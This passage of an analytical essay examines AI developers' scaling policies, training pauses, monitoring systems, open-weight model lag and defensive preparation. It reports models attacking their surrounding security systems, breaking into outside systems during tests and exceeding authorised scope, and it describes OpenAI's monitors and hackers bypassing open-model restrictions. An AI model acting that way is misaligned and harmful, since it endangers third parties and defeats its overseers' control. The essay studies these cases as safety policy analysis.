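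Ambiguity may not have been the main obstacle, though. Anthropic also blames a political climate opposed to regulation and says it would be hard for any single company to meet the later requirements of Anthropic's policy. A perfect test of whether a model can help make biological weapons would not by itself solve either problem.

Cooperation may be harder for AI companies than it was for the students. Every student lost €15 if the group missed its target, whereas the first company to cross a capability threshold may profit from doing so. The game also counted everyone's chips together, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one, but careful developers cannot make up for one that publishes a dangerous model.

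Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider going further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories in July to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Such a clause may be reasonable for one company, but if every company has one, a single reckless release could weaken all their promises.

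In other ways the companies are better placed than the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, who played for real only once, anonymously, and could only make promises. The leading AI developers are few, they know one another and will deal with one another again, and governments can pass laws that bind them.

Governments can also set an exact limit for an uncertain danger, as they did with 1.5°C. They could agree that certain duties begin when a model reaches a particular score on a shared test, even though nobody knows the score at which it becomes dangerous. Companies would then know where to stop, but they would have little reason to stop unless crossing the line had consequences for them. In the game, the consequence was the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is too uncertain for fear of crossing it to make countries cooperate, countries need a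 way to enforce their agreements. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions.

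## What have AI developers done when a threshold came before the safeguards?

AI developers face no treaty backed by trade restrictions, so they have mostly decided for themselves what to do when a model nears a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI have switched safeguards on early, rewritten the rule, slowed a model's development and held models back. Some of these responses burden developers more than others, and not all of them shorten the unprotected period.

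### Acting without proof

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, paired levels of capability with levels of safeguards. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what much more capable models would need.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that any of its models required them. It could do this because it had started early. In October 2024 it had published plans for four layers of protection against misuse: checks on who gets looser restrictions, filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower automated reviews of past use, and a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions. A separate list of security measures included a rule that more than one person must approve access to the model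 weights.

Proof could have taken much longer, since even the eight-month laboratory trial was inconclusive. If Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in May 2025, acting at once probably avoided months without protection. If they had not, the company paid for some filters before it needed them, a cost it considers reasonable.

Anthropic also made its security standard slightly easier to meet that month. On 14 May, it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic published the change and called it minor. But a skilled employee with legitimate access is an obvious candidate to steal a model, and Anthropic did not promise that the new safeguards would stop one.

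In February 2026, Anthropic also acted early, over models that can do AI research and might sabotage it. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the relevant threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Its policy required a written case about such risks only after a model crossed the threshold, but Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

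A developer can act early when the safeguard is a report, or a filter that its engineers know how to build. Anthropic could not act early for its highest levels because some of the safeguards did not exist.

### Changing the rule

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous test results had weakened its case for joint action, governments now cared more about competitiveness and growth, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels.

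Anthropic based its last reason on RAND's finding about the most capable state hackers. RAND added that security against them "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

The new policy lists the protections that Anthropic plans to put in place whatever other companies do, and separately lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry would need at each level of capability. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and grades its own progress toward them. Its regular reports on its models' risks must cover the gaps between the two lists, and outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

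Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's announcement explains the changes at length but does not mention the pause.

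The change has a reasonable defence. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to say so in advance and publish what is missing. Anthropic also rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, when it had less to gain from a convenient definition.

But RAND's finding is a weak reason to drop the pause. The old commitment mattered most when safeguards could not be built in time, because Anthropic would then have had to stop. A stronger reason to drop it is that less careful companies may take the lead if Anthropic stops alone. The strength of that argument depends on how close the rivals are and how much less careful they would be, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't estimate either.

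Anthropic's wider strategy is to show that careful practices are possible so that other companies copy them. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also draws those companies into a race to build more powerful AI, which is a bad bargain if Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". He values the risk reports, which often reveal things that embarrass the companies, but he does not see how anyone could write reporting requirements that an unwilling developer would find hard to game.

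Anthropic has since revised the policy three times:

- *Version 3.1 (2 April)* states that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Any company has that freedom. A commitment is useful because outsiders can expect the company to act on it when acting is expensive, and version 3.1 does not restore that expectation.
- *Version 3.2 (29 April)* allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, to request external reviews of the risk reports and gives it the power to approve the reviewers. This is the most useful of the changes, because managers no longer have the only say over who checks their work.
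- *Version 3.3 (26 May)* alters the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind.

Rewriting the policy did not by itself shorten any unprotected period. It may help indirectly if governments act in response to the published gaps, or if the roadmap speeds up research. By April, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security projects that the first roadmap called for, but it will take longer to learn whether they work. The rewrite put little burden on the company and removed a promise that outsiders could have held it to.

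### How OpenAI slowed down Astra

OpenAI kept its rule and had to apply it in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a model at the High level is released, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. Work on a Critical model may continue if the safeguards are good enough, so the rule is less strict than the commitment to pause at that level described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In a policy statement that September, OpenAI said the framework required it to "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

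Several AI developers reported incidents in 2026 in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. One of these incidents had already led OpenAI to halt some of its work. The table, based on OpenAI's announcements, covers that halt and the later steps on Astra.

| 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded about Astra | What it stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | No finding yet when the halt began | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
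| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security controls |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, and many smaller jobs, on hold |
| 28 August | No new announcement | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Critical, with safeguards good enough for release | Still held back some smaller experiments |

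On paper, OpenAI met its own requirement. It had already judged the safeguards adequate when it formally classed Astra as Critical, and it announced both conclusions together. Counted from the formal classification, there was no unprotected period.

The real period was probably longer. Astra had its abilities before 1 September, and OpenAI had seen strong signs of them by 7 August, 25 days earlier. Nobody outside the company knows how long the model had them before the tests detected them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that, before the changes, the company's monitoring had not covered every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. The rule also gives companies an incentive to test late, because the stricter duty begins when the company recognises a Critical model.

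The pauses reduced the danger during those 25 days because people and software could do less with the model. They also gave engineers time to isolate the computers it ran on.

The new monitoring system shows roughly what such protection requires. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An AI agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so it matters that OpenAI's September announcement describes monitors that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

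OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a fully monitored project would therefore have about 83% of its former capacity (100 ÷ 120). The company reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure for either. The safeguards also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

### Who tested the safeguards?

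The figures in OpenAI's 1 September announcement come from its own testing. Besides the rise from 59% to 91.5% in refusals of forbidden cyber requests, OpenAI reports a test in which it gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Both models ran without the protections that customers' versions have.

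A result of zero is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of attempts, which the announcement does not give. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A company that runs thousands of agents at once would need a much lower rate. OpenAI also based the test on an incident it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

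The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, got worse results when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different tasks, so one does not refute the other, and the filters might have stopped some of the attacks. But OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, and it did much worse than its predecessor on the institute's test.

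The institute's results came out on 28 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI had declared the safeguards sufficient. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, may accept or reject the advice and can go ahead without outside approval.

Astra's limited release reduces misuse by customers if OpenAI was wrong, but it does not protect against a model that exceeds its instructions while working for a trusted customer or for OpenAI.

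### Holding models back

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that it did so "at a real competitive cost". According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the same report.

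Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra kept customers from misusing it, but the model's reported fault could also cause damage inside OpenAI, where employees and other software might still use it. The September pause was therefore also necessary, because it restricted what the most capable models could do within the company.

Anthropic at first said that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it claimed in August that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for one. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). He said that no security incident had prompted the decision,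 and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company delayed full internal use of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure severity, so most of the problems may have been trivial, but it is some evidence that Anthropic used the time to build safeguards.

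Delaying training has a clear advantage over restricting a trained model, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist, and it cannot misbehave. A delay can also shorten the unprotected period by more than the delay itself, if the staff who would have trained the model help to finish the safeguards sooner.

### Did the delay really cost six weeks?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay. On 26 October, before it listed on the stock market, it told prospective investors that it had postponed pretraining a model "for more than a month". The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

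Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A later training run affects future products, so the company could delay it without losing sales that quarter.

Anthropic's share price is of little use in estimating the cost of the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds also had to buy them that day because a large index provider was adding them. Even without those purchases, a rise would show only that investors did not expect the delay to hurt profits much.

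Amodei measures the sacrifice of a six-week pretraining pause in lost lead over competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. In a comment on the post, RogerDearnaley argues that Anthropic is sacrificing more than the six weeks, because it also moved many researchers from improving capabilities to safety.

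An earlier case probably involved a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If a rival had released a similar model without safeguards during those months, the public would have gained little from Anthropic's restraint.

### What a 14-day wait can do

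Amodei also announced an experiment to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei regards this as a small first step and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

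The wait costs less research time than its length suggests, because researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new one would make research *s* times as fast, then:

research time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in 60 days | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
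| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The speedup from a single new model probably falls near the top of this table. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. That doubling took a year and several models. If a new model made progress 1.25 times as fast, the 14-day rule would delay the next model by only about three days.

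The wait is therefore useful mainly because it gives time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests but not for a laboratory trial. Outside evaluators working within the company could use the time well if they had the access that Anthropic promised, but Zvi doubts that they have it. He says AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them fully "employee-like" access, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and much research could both improve safety and help build the next model.

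METR's estimate is also relevant to one of Anthropic's thresholds. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy defines a dangerous level of AI research ability as enough to double the overall rate of AI progress from its 2018 to 2024 pace. METR compared Anthropic's pace on one kind of task with its pace a year earlier, and did not attribute the whole gain to AI. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed, but Anthropic's next risk report should explain how far away it is.

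### When a rival has no safeguards

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic has also made promises that depend on rivals. Besides changing its pause commitment, it offered in June 2026 to slow down if every competitor did the same. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one competitor would refuse.

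Such clauses rest on an argument about added harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless company's model leads to 100 successful attacks. A second, equally capable model without safeguards might add only 20, because most attackers already have what they need. The second company can truthfully say that its safeguards would now prevent less harm than before. But releasing the model without them still adds 20 attacks, and if three more companies reason the same way and each adds 20, the total reaches 180.

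The argument also applies only to misuse by customers. A rival's unprotected model does not make it safer for OpenAI to leave its own weights poorly guarded, or to train a model that breaks out of its test environment. A developer that keeps such a clause should therefore limit it to protections against misuse, and to abilities that the rival's model really has.

A company also needs to know what its rivals are doing before it can apply the clause fairly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI could too easily relax its requirements based on a guess. In 2026, though, it acted better than the clause required by pausing its most capable models despite that uncertainty.

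### Calls for a common pace

By August 2026 the leading developers were all describing what they were doing as "pacing" and had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. The word is vague enough to cover anything from a two-week pause to a slowdown of several years.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI can surpass people, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would rise as safety research and human abilities improved. The first would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does, with perplexity as one of the measures, as Pachocki had suggested eight days earlier. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never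 build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

Altman called this "a high-level idea". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. Without those details, a company could endorse the idea without changing what it does.

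In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, limit the speed of self-improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced AI. Controlling the pace would include blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Anthropic weakened a similar promise of its own in February. Amodei's proposal is consistent with that change if the problem was always that one company would have to stop alone, because a law would stop its American competitors too.

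But he still thinks halting AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes companies can build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland would pause research on AI capabilities as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China refused, he would resume it only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead.

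Their disagreement is largely about how long the safeguards will take. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk from superintelligent AI very small, far longer than America's lead over China, so an American slowdown alone cannot provide enough time. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but he doesn't say when the necessary safeguards will work. If they take three years, a six-week delay provides about 4% of the time needed.

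## What can governments and defenders do before a dangerous AI capability spreads?

A developer's delay protects the public from misuse only while nobody else offers the same capability without safeguards. While a company runs a dangerous model on its own servers, it can choose its customers, watch for misuse, repair its filters and switch the model off. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, nobody can apply these controls to every copy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that people can remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors.

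If warming passes 1.5°C, people could in theory bring it back below that level by removing enough carbon dioxide. But nobody can find and delete every copy of a published AI model. Defenders can still reduce the harm it does. If software makers repair the flaws that a 2026 model can find, the model will still exist in 2028 but will be much less useful to an attacker.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, people know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare for it.

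Toner thinks trying to restrict such a capability forever would fail. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep terrorists from getting AI with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year, because that ability gets cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about anyone who owns a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and that they were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

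For misuse by people who rely on widely available models, the buffer determines how long the public is unprotected:

unprotected period = time defences need − adaptation buffer

Suppose defences take 12 months to build once a closed model has a dangerous capability, and an open-weight model with the same capability follows after 6 months. That leaves 6 months without protection. Toner suggests two ways to give defenders more time. Developers can wait longer before publishing weights, and forecasters can warn of a capability before any model has it. In this example, a two-month delay and a warning four months ahead would be just enough to close the gap, if defenders acted on the warning and could start work without the model.

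Toner does not promise that this will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, and the buffer would end without warning. She also does not apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control, a danger that can begin inside the first company to build such a system.

### How long is the buffer?

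Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking by testing two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the network. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to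 those of Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3, and an earlier one for general ability.

| Who measured it, and when | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
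| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures do not establish a trend, since the two organisations used different tests and Epoch AI's latest cyber estimate falls at the upper end of AISI's range. Defenders should probably plan for four months, because being ready too early does less harm than being ready too late.

The usual lag before open-weight models catch up may also be a poor guide after a sudden jump in ability. AISI says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest gains in hacking it has seen, and that its results do not predict when open-weight models will match them. With a lag of 4 to 10 months, that would happen between August 2026 and February 2027. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's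 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Publication also makes attempts cheaper. At the prices AISI quotes, a long attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. $85 would pay for about 71 attempts with V4-Pro, though each would probably get less far. In the month of GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its restrictions.

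Z.ai lengthened the buffer slightly for its next model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, which is enough time to warn people but not to repair much.

### Where defenders can intervene

Bernardi and colleagues divide the route to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Developers and governments can restrict the first two stages. Society can adapt at the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. The table lists the paper's examples for attacks on critical infrastructure, which are meant as illustrations, not recommendations.

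| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Number of attempts | International justice agreements, better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Share of attempts that succeed | AI-assisted cyber defence, networks for sharing information |
| Remedy | Damage from each success | Spare systems, rapid repair plans, compensation |

The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply, so if each reduces its own part of the problem by 20%, total harm falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of what it was. Defence alone would have to stop almost half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to achieve the same reduction. The real gain may be smaller, because the threat of prison may mainly deter less skilled attackers, leaving those who succeed more often.

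Remedies are especially useful when the buffer is short, because they don't depend on knowing how the attacker will get in. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup within a day is better off whichever flaw the attacker used. Hospitals can also improve their backups without access to an advanced model, so they can begin before anyone has confirmed that a threshold has been crossed.

### Can software makers repair flaws in time?

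Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads. In April 2026, the company gave software makers and operators of important systems early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the results up to 22 May.

In about a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical.

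Checking the possible flaws took longer. By May, people had examined 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Repairs were slower still. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had repaired 75, or 14%. Some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because they could not keep up.

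Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. If that average covers only completed repairs, it leaves out the slower, unfinished ones, which were most of the total. The May figures were also early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it.

The proportion of flaws repaired did not rise much with more time. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, about 12%, or about 90 a month since April. At that rate, maintainers would need about four more years to repair the other 4,458, while open-weight models trail the leading models by months. This estimate is too pessimistic in some respects, because the 4,458 include minor flaws, recently reported flaws and perhaps some that were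 repaired without an announcement. But maintainers would still have to work several times faster to finish within any of the measured lags.

Outsiders doubt some of Anthropic's figures. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger after five months, and more entries that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, so it questions Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of findings are real. A duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first, so duplicates are compatible with that claim, but they do exaggerate how much the project has added. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but it could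 still let an independent auditor check a random sample.

Organisations with paid engineers and control over their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that in an earlier collaboration, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Companies using a publicly available Claude model repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

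A security patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing one can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox patches into working attacks before users received the update. Software makers should therefore keep the time between publishing a patch and delivering it as short as possible. The table compares two hypothetical cases with a six-month buffer.

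| Step | Browser that updates itself | Volunteer-run software inside hospital equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Find and check the flaw | 1 month | 2 months |
| Repair it | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Get the repair to most users | 2 weeks | 12 months |
| Total | 2 months | 17 months |
| Unprotected period | None | 11 months |

A better model for finding flaws would barely help the hospital, because most of its delay comes from installing repairs. Requiring its supplier to deliver repairs within a month would help more, as would disconnecting the equipment from the internet. Maintainers mainly need money and people to check and write repairs.

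Early access also leaves most organisations out. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that only a few hundred pre-approved organisations can use the most capable American cyber models, although nobody knows who the next victims will be. It proposes building defences on open-weight models, and Hugging Face did use GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Giving only a few organisations access can still protect many people if those organisations repair widely used software, because everyone who installs the repairs benefits. But these repairs won't fix a hospital network that staff have set up badly.

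### Why biology is slower

Flaws in human biology stay open to attack far longer than flaws in software. Software makers can copy a repair to a million computers almost free, while vaccines need trials, factories, and someone to inject each dose. People also cannot replace their immune systems as they can replace software. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from the virus's genetic sequence to approval for emergency use, longer than any lag in the table above.

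Biological attackers are slower too, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill. In the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, the AI models of 2025 did not make most of them competent at virology. The need for materials also makes avoidance more promising than in cybersecurity, because companies that make DNA to order can check both the buyer and the order.

Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, watching more closely for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many diseases. She is not a biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch. But broad measures make sense because nobody knows which disease an attacker would choose, and stockpiled masks would also help in a natural pandemic.

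It is hard to say how much time remains. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. AISI warns that its cyber results do not apply to other abilities, so four to seven months would be a guess for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models' safeguards did. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that when people run a capable model on their own hardware, nobody else can detect misuse or enforce restrictions. Since the best defences take years, governments should start building them before they can reliably predict when the danger will arrive.

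### Planning for a crisis nobody can forecast

Governments often prepare for the threats they consider most likely and most harmful. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues propose that governments instead identify the abilities that would help in many different AI crises. The paper uses "capability" for what a government can do, rather than for what an AI model can do.

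Their method has four steps:

1. *Choose varied scenarios.* The researchers consider four kinds of crisis: a biological attack, a cyberattack, loss of control over AI, and a seizure of power with its help. They define three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This guards against planning for one favourite threat. Of 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 concerned terrorism.
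2. *List possible actions.* Each consists of a verb and a target, such as containing a model's deployment.
3. *Rate every action in every scenario.* Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions: does the action apply, could the government carry it out in time without special preparation, and is it irreplaceable? They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. *Apply a decision rule.* A "no-regret" rule favours actions that help at least moderately in many scenarios without severe side effects. A "decisive" rule counts only actions with the top score for effectiveness.

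In a pilot, mobilising government institutions and working jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. However, mobilising institutions met the "decisive" rule in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. Mobilising institutions is therefore useful in almost any crisis but rarely enough to end one.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules agree, a government could begin preparing before it decides how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules they compared agree partly because they all accept any action with at least a middling score for effectiveness. The fifth has a stricter standard and produced the only different ranking.

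The pilot is too small to base a budget on. It covered 13 of 65 government capabilities, and the researchers rated each one themselves, at most twice. They say they consider the particular ranking tentative. The finding about loss of control still deserves a fuller test. In some of those scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 actions had no substitute, so missing a single one could ruin the response. Biological scenarios needed far fewer irreplaceable actions, and existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological attacks and cyberattacks than for loss of control.

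### Plans that do not fit together

Even good plans can fail if each organisation writes its own without seeing the others. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies cover when a company will test, restrict or withhold a model, but include little on how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a cloud provider might plan to shut down a runaway model when the government orders it to, while the government plans to wait for a report from the developer, and the developer plans to finish its own investigation first. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they could delay the shutdown by several days.

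Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what they would do in each one, what would make them act, and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts in the filings and could restrict access to them. Some restriction seems necessary, because a detailed plan for defending a power grid would also be useful to an attacker.

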